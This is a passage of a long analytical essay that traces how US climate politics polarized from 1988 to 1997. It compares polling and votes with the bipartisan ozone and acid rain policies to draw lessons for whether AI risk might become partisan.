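# How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and what that predicts for AI risk

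## What it means for an issue to become partisan, and how far climate change has gone

Climate change, the long-term warming of the Earth caused mostly by burning coal, oil and gas, first drew political attention in the United States in the late 1980s. Republicans and Democrats showed similar levels of interest and concern at the time. Today few issues divide the two parties more, in Congress or among voters. Scientists became more certain over the same decades that people are causing the warming, so doubt among experts cannot explain the split. This history interests people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because AI risk entered national politics only recently and could also become partisan.

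### Gaps, sorting and cues

The *partisan gap* on a question is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. *Polarization* is the growth of that gap over time. It is *elite polarization* when politicians move apart and *mass polarization* when voters do. A gap can exist for decades without polarization. Gallup's 2017 analysis *Partisan Differences Growing on a Number of Issues* found that both parties had become more liberal on same-sex marriage and marijuana since the early 2000s, while the gap between them had barely changed.

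The gap between the parties can also grow while national opinion stays the same, because voters can switch parties without changing their minds about an issue. Imagine 200 voters, 100 in each party, with 47 Democrats and 33 Republicans who worry a great deal about some problem. The gap is 14 points, and 40% of all voters worry. Now 25 of the worried Republicans become Democrats, and 25 unworried Democrats become Republicans. Each party still has 100 members, but 72 Democrats and only 8 Republicans worry. The gap has grown to 64 points, while the national figure is still 40%.

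Political scientists call this *party sorting*, in which people bring their party and their views into line with each other. People can also sort by keeping their party and changing their view. If 25 unworried Democrats start to worry and 25 worried Republicans stop, the totals are again 72 and 8. Two ordinary polls taken years apart reach different people, so a researcher would have to follow the same voters over time to tell whether they had changed their party or their view.

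Guber (2017) reviewed the research in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* and concluded that most people lack the expertise to judge the science, so they rely on shortcuts, such as following their own party's position. An *elite cue* is a signal of that position from a politician or other prominent figure. Guber's example is a Senate exchange from February 2015, from which viewers could learn where each party stood even if they understood none of the science. Jim Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to mock reports that 2014 had been the warmest year on record. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat on the same committee, replied with NASA satellite maps and a list of scientific societies.

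Political leaders' cues can also turn opponents against a position. *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, an essay from the environmental think tank the Breakthrough Institute, stresses that a Republican who hears a leading Democrat call for climate action may doubt the message because of who is speaking. Researchers disagree about how much of the climate gap arose this way. Politicians also respond to their voters, so when leaders and voters shift together, the shift alone does not show who led.

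### What the polls show

Since 1989 Gallup has asked Americans whether they personally worry about global warming a great deal, a fair amount, only a little or not at all. The most often quoted figures are a partisan gap of 14 points in 2000 and 49 points in 2017. The Breakthrough Institute's essay mistakenly presents these as the gap in worrying "a great deal". They come from Gallup's 2017 analysis, which combined "a great deal" and "a fair amount". In 2017, 89% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans gave one of those two answers.

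The slip matters little for 2017, because the gap on "a great deal" alone was almost the same. Norman's *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*, Gallup's report on its March 2017 poll, put it at 48 points. Norman's figures for the combined answer, 90% and 36%, give a gap of 54 points rather than 49, so published figures differ even for the same year. The 14-point gap for 2000, however, applies only to the combined measure. The party tables in Gallup (2025) show that by March 2025 the gap was 62 points on "a great deal" and 69 on the combined answer. A year later, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, just 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, the lowest share on record. If Democrats were near their average since 2017, the gap on that answer was about 63 points.

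Gallup also asks respondents what causes global warming and whether it will pose a serious threat in their lifetimes. Gallup's *Partisan Gap Global Warming Grows* gives the early figures for the question about the threat.

| Gallup question | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry a great deal | 2009–2016 average | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| | 2017 | 66% | 18% | 48 |
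| | 2025 | 70% | 8% | 62 |
| Warming due more to human activity | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Serious threat in own lifetime | 1997 | 36% | 21% | 15 |
| | 2008 | 50% | 29% | 21 |
| | 2026 | 68% | 12% | 56 |

The two parties contributed to the gap unequally and at different times. Gallup's 2017 analysis attributed its widening in the mid-2000s largely to growing skepticism among Republicans. After 2016, most of the change in worry came from Democrats, partly because worry among Republicans was already too low to fall much further. On the threat question, both parties' shares rose between 1997 and 2008, but the gap widened because the Democrats' share rose faster.

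The share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change was 40% in both April 2000 and March 2025, much as in the invented country of 200 voters. But the match depends partly on the starting year, because the share fluctuated and 2000 was a high point. It was 24% in 1997 and 25% in 2011. The share who do not worry at all also doubled, from 12% in 2000 to 24% in 2025, which sorting alone would not produce.

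Small changes in these gaps may not reflect real shifts in opinion. Norman gives a margin of error of plus or minus 7 points for each party, which implies a margin of about 10 points for the gap between them and 14 for a change in that gap. The rise from 48 points to 62 equals that 14-point margin, while the changes since the turn of the century far exceed it. Gallup also changed its wording from "the 'greenhouse effect' or global warming" to "global warming" in 2009, and later to "global warming or climate change".

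The answers a poll offers affect its results. When Gallup asks about the cause of warming, it offers only human activities or natural changes, both of which imply that warming is happening. *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (Branch, 2026) reproduces the full question. The Pew Research Center also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming, or that they are not sure. In March 2026, 64% of all Americans blamed human activity in Gallup's poll and 48% did in Pew's. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans chose human activity in Pew's poll that month, a gap of 54 points. Pew also counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Gallup reports independents separately.

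Gallup and Pew also disagree about the recent trend. In Gallup's polls, the share of Republicans who blame human activity fell from 40% in 2017 to 28% in 2026. In Pew's, it has hardly moved since 2016, and the gap between the parties has been at least 46 points in every survey. The difference may arise because unsure Republicans, when Gallup makes them choose, now pick the answer they associate with their party. Some poll answers certainly do partly express party loyalty. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* found that 60% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought the environment was improving in March 2026, and that these opinions change with the president's party.

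Support for a policy also differs from worry and belief. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats favoured taking part in international efforts on climate change. That 38-point gap is large, but a majority of each party was in favour. Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

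Even so, climate change had the widest gap between the parties in the share of people who worried a great deal, out of the 19 national and environmental problems Norman compared. The gap was 28 points for polluted drinking water, 8 for the economy, and 28 in the opposite direction for illegal immigration. General hostility between the parties affected all of these subjects in 2017, so it does not by itself explain why climate change had the widest gap.

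### What the votes show

The usual measure for Congress is a score from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental advocacy group that has rated members since 1970. The score is the percentage of selected recorded votes on which a member took the side LCV considers pro-environment. Guber cites research that found a gap of more than 70 points between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 2013. For 2017, Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans* reported averages of 93% for Senate Democrats and 1% for Senate Republicans, 46 of whom scored zero.

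LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard* for 2025 shows the same pattern among party leaders. Democratic leaders averaged 97 in the Senate and 99 in the House, while Republican leaders averaged 2 and 0. *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (Cama, 2026) reports that 118 Democrats had a perfect score. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, got 31, which is now unusually high for a Republican.

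These numbers overstate the distance between the parties, because LCV selects votes that separate members and leaves out nearly all measures on which everyone agrees. A law like the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, which passed the Senate with no votes against, would normally not count. The 2025 edition also includes votes on democracy and on some of the president's nominees, and counts the year's main budget bill twice. The mix of votes also changes from year to year, so a shift of a few points means little. In 2025, for example, Senate Democrats forced several votes on clean energy and public lands and lost them. But the parties are also divided on climate change alone. On House votes about it, the party averages were already far apart in 2007 and had moved further apart by 2021, and members who regularly voted against their own party had nearly vanished.

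### What polarization does to policy

A *veto point* is a stage at which somebody can stop a policy, and American government has many of them. A bill needs to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past delaying tactics. It also needs the president's signature, and it may then have to survive a court challenge. Neither party tends to hold a large majority for long, so a law usually needs support from both to pass and to outlast the next change of power. When the parties vote as blocs, that support is missing, and presidents turn to executive action, which their successors can undo. Barack Obama used executive action to limit carbon pollution from power plants. Donald Trump reversed many of Obama's policies, Joe Biden began reversing Trump's on his first day, and Trump has since reversed Biden's.

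Polarization may also have helped climate policy by making Democrats more cohesive. In 2009 they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress but could not pass a national cap-and-trade law, which would have limited total emissions and let polluters buy and sell permits. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the bill, many of them from places that depended on coal or heavy industry, and it died in the Senate in 2010. Over the next decade, the party lost seats in such places and gained seats with many educated professionals, who had less to fear from a move to clean energy. Climate change rose on the party's agenda, and defecting became riskier for its members. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest federal climate law up to that time, through a Senate split 50–50 with no Republican votes. They used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple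 majority. Democrats stayed united even though the bill included concessions to Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, that environmental justice groups disliked.

This argument is persuasive about how the law passed but much weaker on whether such a law can last. Cohesion helps whichever party is in power, and a party has no reason to defend a law that the other passed alone. In 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to pass a budget bill that, in LCV's words, "gutted" the act's climate and clean energy provisions.

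Some climate-related work continued despite the party conflict. Texas added more wind and solar capacity in 2021 than any other state because it has the wind, sun and land, regardless of its politicians' views on climate policy. Preparing for floods and fires may also prove less divisive than cutting emissions, because Republican-voting counties face more of both dangers and a governor can pay for flood defences without mentioning climate change, as Ron DeSantis did in Florida.

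### From one case to a forecast

*AI risk* means the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It excludes job losses, higher power bills and the environmental impact of AI data centers, which Gallup included among its environmental worries in March 2026, because a person can care about any of these without thinking about catastrophe. The history of climate change can supply a list of *drivers*, meaning proposed causes that anyone can check for in both subjects, such as industry money or remedies that involve taxes and regulation. One case cannot give the odds that AI risk will polarize. The next step is to judge how much each driver mattered for climate change, using timing, experiments and comparison with environmental problems on which the parties cooperated, and then to look for each one in the politics of AI. If a driver mattered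 a great deal for climate change and is missing for AI, that is evidence against a repeat. A driver that was present but had little effect is almost no evidence either way. The forecast also has to account for the parties being much further apart now than when climate change entered politics, so a driver that took ten years to divide voters in the 1990s might take far less time today.

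## Ozone depletion and acid rain: two problems both parties acted on, 1985 to 1990

When climate change drew national attention, Congress and the White House were already dealing with two other problems caused by industrial gases. Refrigerants and spray-can propellants were thinning the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Sulfur from coal-fired power plants was making rain acidic enough to harm lakes and forests. For each problem, large majorities of both parties backed a federal limit that cost companies money. Either these problems differed from climate change in some way that mattered, or Congress faced them at a better time.

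### Reagan and the ozone treaty

The chemicals thinning the ozone layer were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift upward and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts that American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC propellants, but refrigerators, air conditioners and foam makers still used CFCs. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957.

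International negotiations began in earnest in December 1986, and members of Ronald Reagan's cabinet soon objected to the cuts American diplomats sought. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the dissenters, who questioned the science and the cost. He proposed a campaign to get people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. After widespread ridicule, he said the campaign was only one of several options. Secretary of State George Shultz and the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, wanted a treaty with firm cuts.

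In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, compared the costs and benefits of limiting CFCs. It found that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the cost. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero*, 2024). An EPA estimate that Sunstein reprints put the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion.

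These totals included skin cancers as late as 2165. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that the case for regulation became overwhelming once officials gave future generations the same weight as their own. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

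Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18, 1987, that he did not yet "have the answers". Within a week he had decided every disputed point in favour of the State Department and the EPA. Of the eleven agencies listed in the Domestic Policy Council's memo to him, which bears his initials, only those two wanted the further 30% cut to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Six wanted the cut to depend on a later vote, and three did not want to schedule it at all.

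Accounts differ on why he did so. Sunstein gives most of the credit to the economic analysis. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, replies that the White House long resisted the treaty and that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. The National Security Archive credits Shultz's private lobbying as well as the economists, but admits that the crucial week remains "something of a mystery". The memo suggests a further motive, which even an opponent of regulation could share. It warned that without a treaty, Congress and the courts might force American companies alone to cut CFCs, putting them at a disadvantage abroad.

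In September 1987 the United States and about two dozen other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a freeze on CFCs and then a 50% cut by 1998. The Senate approved it unanimously on March 14, 1988. Before Reagan made his decision, the Senate had voted 80–2 to urge him to seek cuts of at least 50%.

DuPont, the American company that invented CFCs and made about a quarter of the world's supply, changed its position in stages. In the 1970s a senior executive told a Senate panel that the threat to ozone was "purely speculative". In 1986, as research on substitutes advanced, the company supported international limits. But in early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that the company reversed that decision three weeks later. Heckert cited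 new findings from a panel of scientists that NASA had assembled.

The company also had commercial reasons. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that DuPont could expect a better market for their replacements under international rules. American producers had also lost most of their spray-can business to the 1978 ban while European rivals kept theirs, so a worldwide limit would make competition more equal.

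### A market in permits to pollute

Acid rain divided politicians by region. In the 1970s power companies met local air standards partly by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, many over 500 feet high. The stacks sent sulfur dioxide tens or hundreds of miles downwind, and much of it fell as acid in the Northeast. Northeastern politicians wanted the pollution stopped, but politicians in the Midwest and Appalachia feared higher electricity bills and the loss of mining jobs, because their regions' coal was high in sulfur.

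The deadlock lasted through most of the 1980s. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate's Democrats, defended the miners of his home state, West Virginia. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a downwind state, replaced him as majority leader. That same month George H. W. Bush, who had promised during his campaign to act on acid rain, became president.

Bush's staff wanted a cheaper method than ordering every plant to install the same equipment. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that favoured markets when most environmentalists distrusted them, helped design one. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) note in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that many people objected to the very idea of trading "rights to pollute". Both economists had reason to think well of the plan, since Schmalensee served on Bush's Council of Economic Advisers and Stavins had directed a study that promoted emissions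 trading to both parties.

The resulting system, part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, is the best-known early example of cap-and-trade. It worked as follows:

1. Congress capped the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit in a year. The first phase, from 1995, covered the 263 dirtiest coal-burning units. From 2000 a national cap of 8.95 million tons, about half the 1980 level, covered some 3,200 units.
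2. The government divided the cap into permits, each good for one ton, and gave nearly all of them to the plants for free.
3. Each plant measured its emissions continuously and had to hold a permit for every ton it emitted. The fine for a ton without a permit was $2,000.
4. A plant that cut its emissions below its allocation could sell the spare permits or save them for later years. A plant that exceeded its allocation had to buy more.

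Suppose two plants each emit 20,000 tons and receive 10,000 permits. Plant A can cut emissions for $200 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B would have to install equipment, which would cost $800 for each ton it cuts. Plant A makes extra cuts and sells 5,000 permits to Plant B at $500 each.

| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Tons Plant A cuts | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost to Plant A | $2 million | $3 million minus $2.5 million from sales = $0.5 million |
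| Tons Plant B cuts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost to Plant B | $8 million | $4 million plus $2.5 million for permits = $6.5 million |
| Total emissions left | 20,000 tons | 20,000 tons |
| Total cost | $10 million | $7 million |

Both plants save $1.5 million, and the air is just as clean. Total emissions depend only on the cap, so Congress could distribute the permits to win votes without weakening the environmental result. Congress also added incentives for scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from smoke, so that some plants could keep burning high-sulfur coal. Byrd also wanted to compensate miners who lost their jobs, but his amendment failed by one vote.

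The Senate passed its version of the bill 89–11, with the support of 87% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats. The House passed its version 401–21, with support that Schmalensee and Stavins put at 87% of Republicans and 96% of Democrats. In October 1990, the House passed the compromise between the two versions 401–25, and the Senate passed it 89–10.

Around 1990, forecasts for the EPA put the eventual cost of the sulfur program at roughly $2 billion to $6 billion a year. Schmalensee and Stavins collected estimates of the actual cost that range from $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Trading was only part of the reason for the lower cost. Congress had deregulated the railroads years earlier, which made it much cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal east from Wyoming and Montana. About a third of the early emissions cuts came from that change. Power plants' sulfur emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004,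 even though coal-fired generation grew by 25%.

### Why the parties did not split

Industry-funded doubt cannot explain why climate change became partisan when ozone depletion and acid rain did not, because companies disputed the science of all three. DuPont helped start a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, in 1980. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's hostile history of the company, claims that in 1986 the Alliance was still calling the science too uncertain to justify action. Coal and power companies argued much the same about acid rain, as conservative think tanks later did about climate change. Ozone differed because DuPont, the leading doubter, came to expect a profit from the remedy.

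What CFC makers stood to gain or lose seems to have mattered more than how few of them there were. A small number of producers makes a deal simpler, which is why some argue that ozone was an easy problem, but it can also make resistance simpler. The British government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC makers, and opposed strict limits until after the Montreal meeting.

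Substitutes changed what producers stood to gain, although they reached the market later than the usual account says. After DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs, company officials still said that replacements for the main uses, above all refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In August 1988, months after the Senate had approved the treaty, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that CFC users knew of nothing as efficient or durable. DuPont needed only a good prospect of substitutes, and the threat of regulation gave it a reason to develop them. For acid rain, the substitute was cleaner coal. Climate change differed greatly in this respect. In 1990, coal, oil and gas as a whole had no replacement that was nearly as cheap, and their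 producers could not expect to dominate the market for one.

A favourable balance of costs and benefits explains the agreement on ozone better than the agreement on acid rain. Sunstein bases his whole comparison of the ozone and climate treaties on this balance. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, whereas prominent studies found that the later Kyoto climate treaty would cost the country more than it gained. But some studies in 1990 estimated that the acid rain program's costs would be about equal to its benefits, and it still passed easily. Only afterwards did it become clear that the benefits far exceeded the costs. Researchers now put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, almost all from reduced exposure to fine particles, a danger that few in Congress had in mind. So the parties could agree without a favourable balance of costs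 and benefits, at least when the total cost was modest and Congress could ease it for the regions that had to pay.

The harm from ozone loss was vivid but not especially near. Skin cancer frightened people, and a "hole" in a protective shield was easy to picture. But the hole was over Antarctica, and the memo to Reagan projected significant depletion by 2040 if nothing changed. Sunstein's best evidence that vividness moved the public is the fall in aerosol sales in the 1970s. But shoppers sacrificed almost nothing by giving up spray cans, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to fear and how much to the ease of giving them up. Acid rain's visible damage was mostly in certain regions, which helps explain why the fight was regional.

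A Republican president's sponsorship mattered differently in the two cases. On ozone, 80 senators had asked for deep cuts before Reagan made up his mind, and the White House kept his decision quiet, so the senators cannot have been following his lead. They may have made it easier for him to agree. On acid rain, Bush's proposal helped end a long stalemate, but he and Mitchell took up their posts in the same month, and nobody can say how much either would have achieved alone. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* concludes more broadly that belief in small government did not oblige Republicans to oppose environmental rules. It did push some of them to do so, including Hodel and his allies, but they lost the argument within their party in 1987.

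Cap-and-trade's Republican origins also did not keep conservatives from opposing it later. Reagan's EPA used trading to phase out leaded gasoline, and George W. Bush's EPA tried to extend the sulfur market in 2005. Conservatives in Congress attacked the 2009 climate bill as "cap-and-tax", and only 4% of House Republicans voted for it. Schmalensee and Stavins call this ironic, but the climate bill differed from the sulfur market. The sulfur market applied almost entirely to power plants, and the government gave the permits away. The climate bill covered the whole economy and came after President Obama had proposed auctioning every permit. Because auctions raise revenue, that proposal made it easier to compare the bill to a tax.

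Timing is the hardest explanation to rule out. From the 1970s through much of the 1990s, Schmalensee and Stavins write, votes on environmental bills usually split by region rather than by party. Many environmental bills would have won votes from both parties in 1987 or 1990, whatever their cost and whoever caused the pollution. Climate change briefly followed the same pattern. In 1992 the Senate approved the first United Nations climate treaty without recording individual votes, although the treaty set no binding limits and so required little of anyone.

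A later vote gives a rough way to separate timing from the other explanations. In 2016 countries agreed to amend the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that had replaced many CFCs and that also warm the climate. American chemical companies supported the amendment because they were already selling the next generation of replacements. The Senate approved it in 2022, long after the parties had divided over climate change, by 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favour. Support had been unanimous in 1988, so the growing division between the parties had reduced it. But the Republican votes suggest that an industry with something to gain could still win the support of a good part of the party.

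## From shared concern to the first party split, 1988 to 1997

On June 23, 1988, during the worst American drought in 50 years, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. He said he was 99% certain and that it was time to "stop waffling". Many climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and AI Impacts notes that a few rebuked him in public. This disagreement over certainty had nothing to do with party.

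Ten weeks later George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, told a crowd in Michigan that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect". The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported his promise to convene a global conference on the environment within a year of taking office. Time's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here's What Changed* quotes him as saying that such issues "know no ideology". His Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, also promised an aggressive approach, so voters who looked to party leaders for cues would have found the same one on both sides.

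Congress was no more divided. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan had signed the Global Climate Protection Act, sponsored by Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware. In 1989 Claudine Schneider, a Republican representative from Rhode Island, introduced a far more ambitious bill, the Global Warming Prevention Act. Schneider's bill never became law, and Biden's act required the government to draw up a climate policy but did not require anyone to cut emissions.

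Public concern was also widespread but weak, and it remained so in September 1997. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) found that 77% of Americans thought the world had probably been warming. Only 33% expected climate change to be a very or extremely serious national problem, compared with 76% for crime, and just 9% called global warming extremely important to them personally. Although 88% wanted the government to limit air pollution from businesses, this is weak evidence of support for limits on carbon dioxide. The researchers asked about "air pollution" because people in their focus groups did not distinguish it from greenhouse gases. To reduce such pollution, 77% were willing to pay more for energy, but the question named no amount.

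### The argument inside the Bush administration

Once Bush took office, his advisers disagreed about whether to accept limits on emissions. William Reilly, who ran the EPA, wanted the United States to help lead the negotiations for a climate treaty. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff and an engineer by training, distrusted the computer models behind the forecasts and feared the cost of acting on them. In November 1989, at a conference in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, American delegates declined to back a deadline for freezing emissions. Krosnick and colleagues write that officials' opposition to a treaty that year set off a heated debate in the media about whether warming was happening.

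Observers cited by E&E News say the administration worked against meaningful climate policy almost from the start, even as it took strong positions on air pollution. Sununu's personal influence explains only part of this, because the government kept refusing "targets and timetables" (fixed cuts by fixed dates) after he resigned in December 1991.

That refusal was the main sticking point before the Earth Summit, the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The other countries gave way, and Bush flew to Rio and signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The treaty committed countries only to report their emissions and make plans to reduce them. *Melting the Polarization Around Climate Change Politics* (Jaffe, 2018) interprets Bush's speech there as a "sincere, if begrudging" acceptance of the science. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, told a Senate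 hearing that the administration had been the largest obstacle to progress.

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so many members of both parties must have voted for it that year, although the Senate did not record individual votes. Bush's negotiators had already removed the part that would have cost money.

The presidential campaign that autumn provided one of the first partisan cues. Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate and won the endorsement of environmental groups, such as the Sierra Club, that had mostly stayed out of party contests. Bush had approved the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, but he began calling Gore "Mr. Ozone". In a speech published by GovInfo (1992), he told supporters that Clinton and Gore would "screech this country to a halt". Some Democrats had made it easier to suspect that they were using climate change as a pretext for policies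 they already wanted. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, had said that even if the theory of global warming was wrong, treating it as real would mean "doing the right thing anyway" on energy.

### The tax on energy

Clinton's first budget, in 1993, contained a tax on the heat content of fuel, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). Its main purpose was to reduce the federal deficit, though people often remember it as a carbon tax. As AI Impacts points out, it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, and exempted solar, wind and geothermal power.

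A tax on heat is a clumsy way to discourage emissions. Coal releases about 1.75 times as much carbon dioxide as natural gas for the same heat, so a uniform tax per BTU charges about 1.75 times as much for a ton of carbon dioxide from gas as for a ton from coal. The administration had a political reason to tax heat instead of carbon. A carbon tax would have hit coal states hardest, and powerful Democrats represented some of them.

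Industries that used a lot of energy then asked for exemptions. Each exemption reduced the tax's revenue and encouraged other industries to ask for their own, without making the tax any more popular in Congress. In May 1993 the House passed the budget bill containing the tax by 219–213. No Republican voted for it, and 38 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, Democrats had a majority of only two on the Finance Committee, so David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, could block the tax by himself. Senators dropped it and raised the gasoline tax by 4.3 cents a gallon instead.

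House Democrats took a political risk by voting for a tax that Senate Democrats then abandoned. They coined the phrase "getting BTU'd" for this, and many concluded that they should not vote for a painful energy measure unless they knew the Senate would follow. The administration's climate plan of October 1993 relied mostly on voluntary programs.

In November 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. Some Democrats who had supported the energy tax lost their seats, but it is hard to say how many lost because of it. The budget they had voted for also raised income taxes, the National Rifle Association was campaigning against supporters of a ban on assault weapons, and Newt Gingrich, who led the Republican effort, had turned hundreds of local races into a national one. The new majority held fewer hearings on climate change and invited about as many sceptics as mainstream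 scientists to those it held.

### Byrd-Hagel and Kyoto

Meanwhile, the scientific case was getting stronger. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that the Reagan administration had helped design, concluded for the first time that human activity was a likely cause of the warming. That year, at a meeting in Berlin, governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for developed countries only. Clinton's negotiators accepted this division on the grounds that rich countries had produced most of the emissions so far.

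In July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, Japan, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against signing any climate agreement that bound developed countries without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period. Senators also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution's sponsors were Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who had defended his state's miners in the fight over acid rain, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican.

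A unanimous vote on a non-binding resolution can hide much disagreement. Senators who wanted a strong treaty, such as John Kerry of Massachusetts, could treat the first condition as advice to bring China and India in, while those who wanted no treaty could expect both countries to refuse. The second condition gave opponents another reason to reject a treaty, since nobody had defined serious harm.

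The talks in Kyoto nearly collapsed, and Gore, by then vice president, flew in to help save them. The resulting Kyoto Protocol called for the United States to cut its emissions to an average of 7% below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, so it failed the Senate's first condition. The administration signed the protocol in November 1998, which kept the United States involved in the continuing negotiations. But it said it would not ask for the Senate's approval until important developing countries agreed to take part.

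The protocol had little chance of Senate approval, which required 67 votes if every senator was present. Even if all five senators who had missed the Byrd-Hagel vote supported it, 62 of the other 95 would have had to accept terms they had just rejected. AI Impacts is unsure whether to blame the Senate for constraining the negotiators or the administration for ignoring the Senate. The Berlin agreement suggests that both were partly to blame, because in it the administration had already promised other governments the exemption that the senators refused to accept in 1997.

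### What the autumn of 1997 did to voters

On October 6, 1997, Clinton opened a campaign for the coming treaty with a televised White House conference. Gore and Clinton argued for action, prominent Republicans expressed doubt, and business groups, including the Global Climate Coalition, bought advertisements against a treaty. Four television networks carried 12 stories on global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December.

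Krosnick and colleagues had finished a telephone survey of 688 adults the day before the conference. After the Kyoto talks, they asked 725 other adults the same questions. The national averages barely changed. The share who thought the world had been warming went from 77% to 79%, and the share who thought warming would be bad went from 61% to 58%. But the gap between self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew on all four questions for which the researchers reported it.

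| Share agreeing, before → after | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has been happening | 73% → 87% | 68% → 69% | 5 → 18 |
| Warming will happen | 75% → 77% | 66% → 55% | 9 → 22 |
| Government should limit businesses' air pollution | 88% → 94% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that get US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

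The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that voters followed the leaders they trusted and so moved in opposite directions. Republicans moved away from the administration on only two of the four questions. On whether warming had been happening, nearly all the change was among Democrats, and on aid, both groups moved in the same direction.

The groups were also very small, with 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans in the first survey and 73 and 89 in the second. The gap grew by 13 points on each question, but with samples that small, the margin of error for the change is about 18 points on the first question and 19 on the second. None of the four increases exceeds its margin of error. The share of respondents calling themselves strong Democrats also fell from 17% to 10%. If the less committed had stopped using the label, those who remained might have looked more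 convinced without anyone changing their mind.

*American Opinion on Global Warming*, a shorter account by the same researchers in Resources, reports a result that fits the idea that people follow their party when they know little about an issue. The party gap on whether global warming had been happening grew from 1 point to 20 among people who said they knew little or nothing about it, but only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. But these subgroups were drawn from groups that were already small. On the question about foreign aid, the gap among those who said they knew more reportedly shrank by 20 points in three months, which looks more like noise than a real change in opinion.

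Gallup's polling does not show a clear break either. Jaffe cites a poll from early November 1997, a month into the campaign, in which 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats said the effects of global warming had already begun. Yet Gallup found the parties already 15 points apart that year on whether global warming would seriously threaten them in their lifetimes. The study of autumn 1997 is plausible early evidence of a pattern that much larger polls later confirmed, but it is too small to show that the Kyoto campaign caused the split.

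### Bad bills, or any binding limit?

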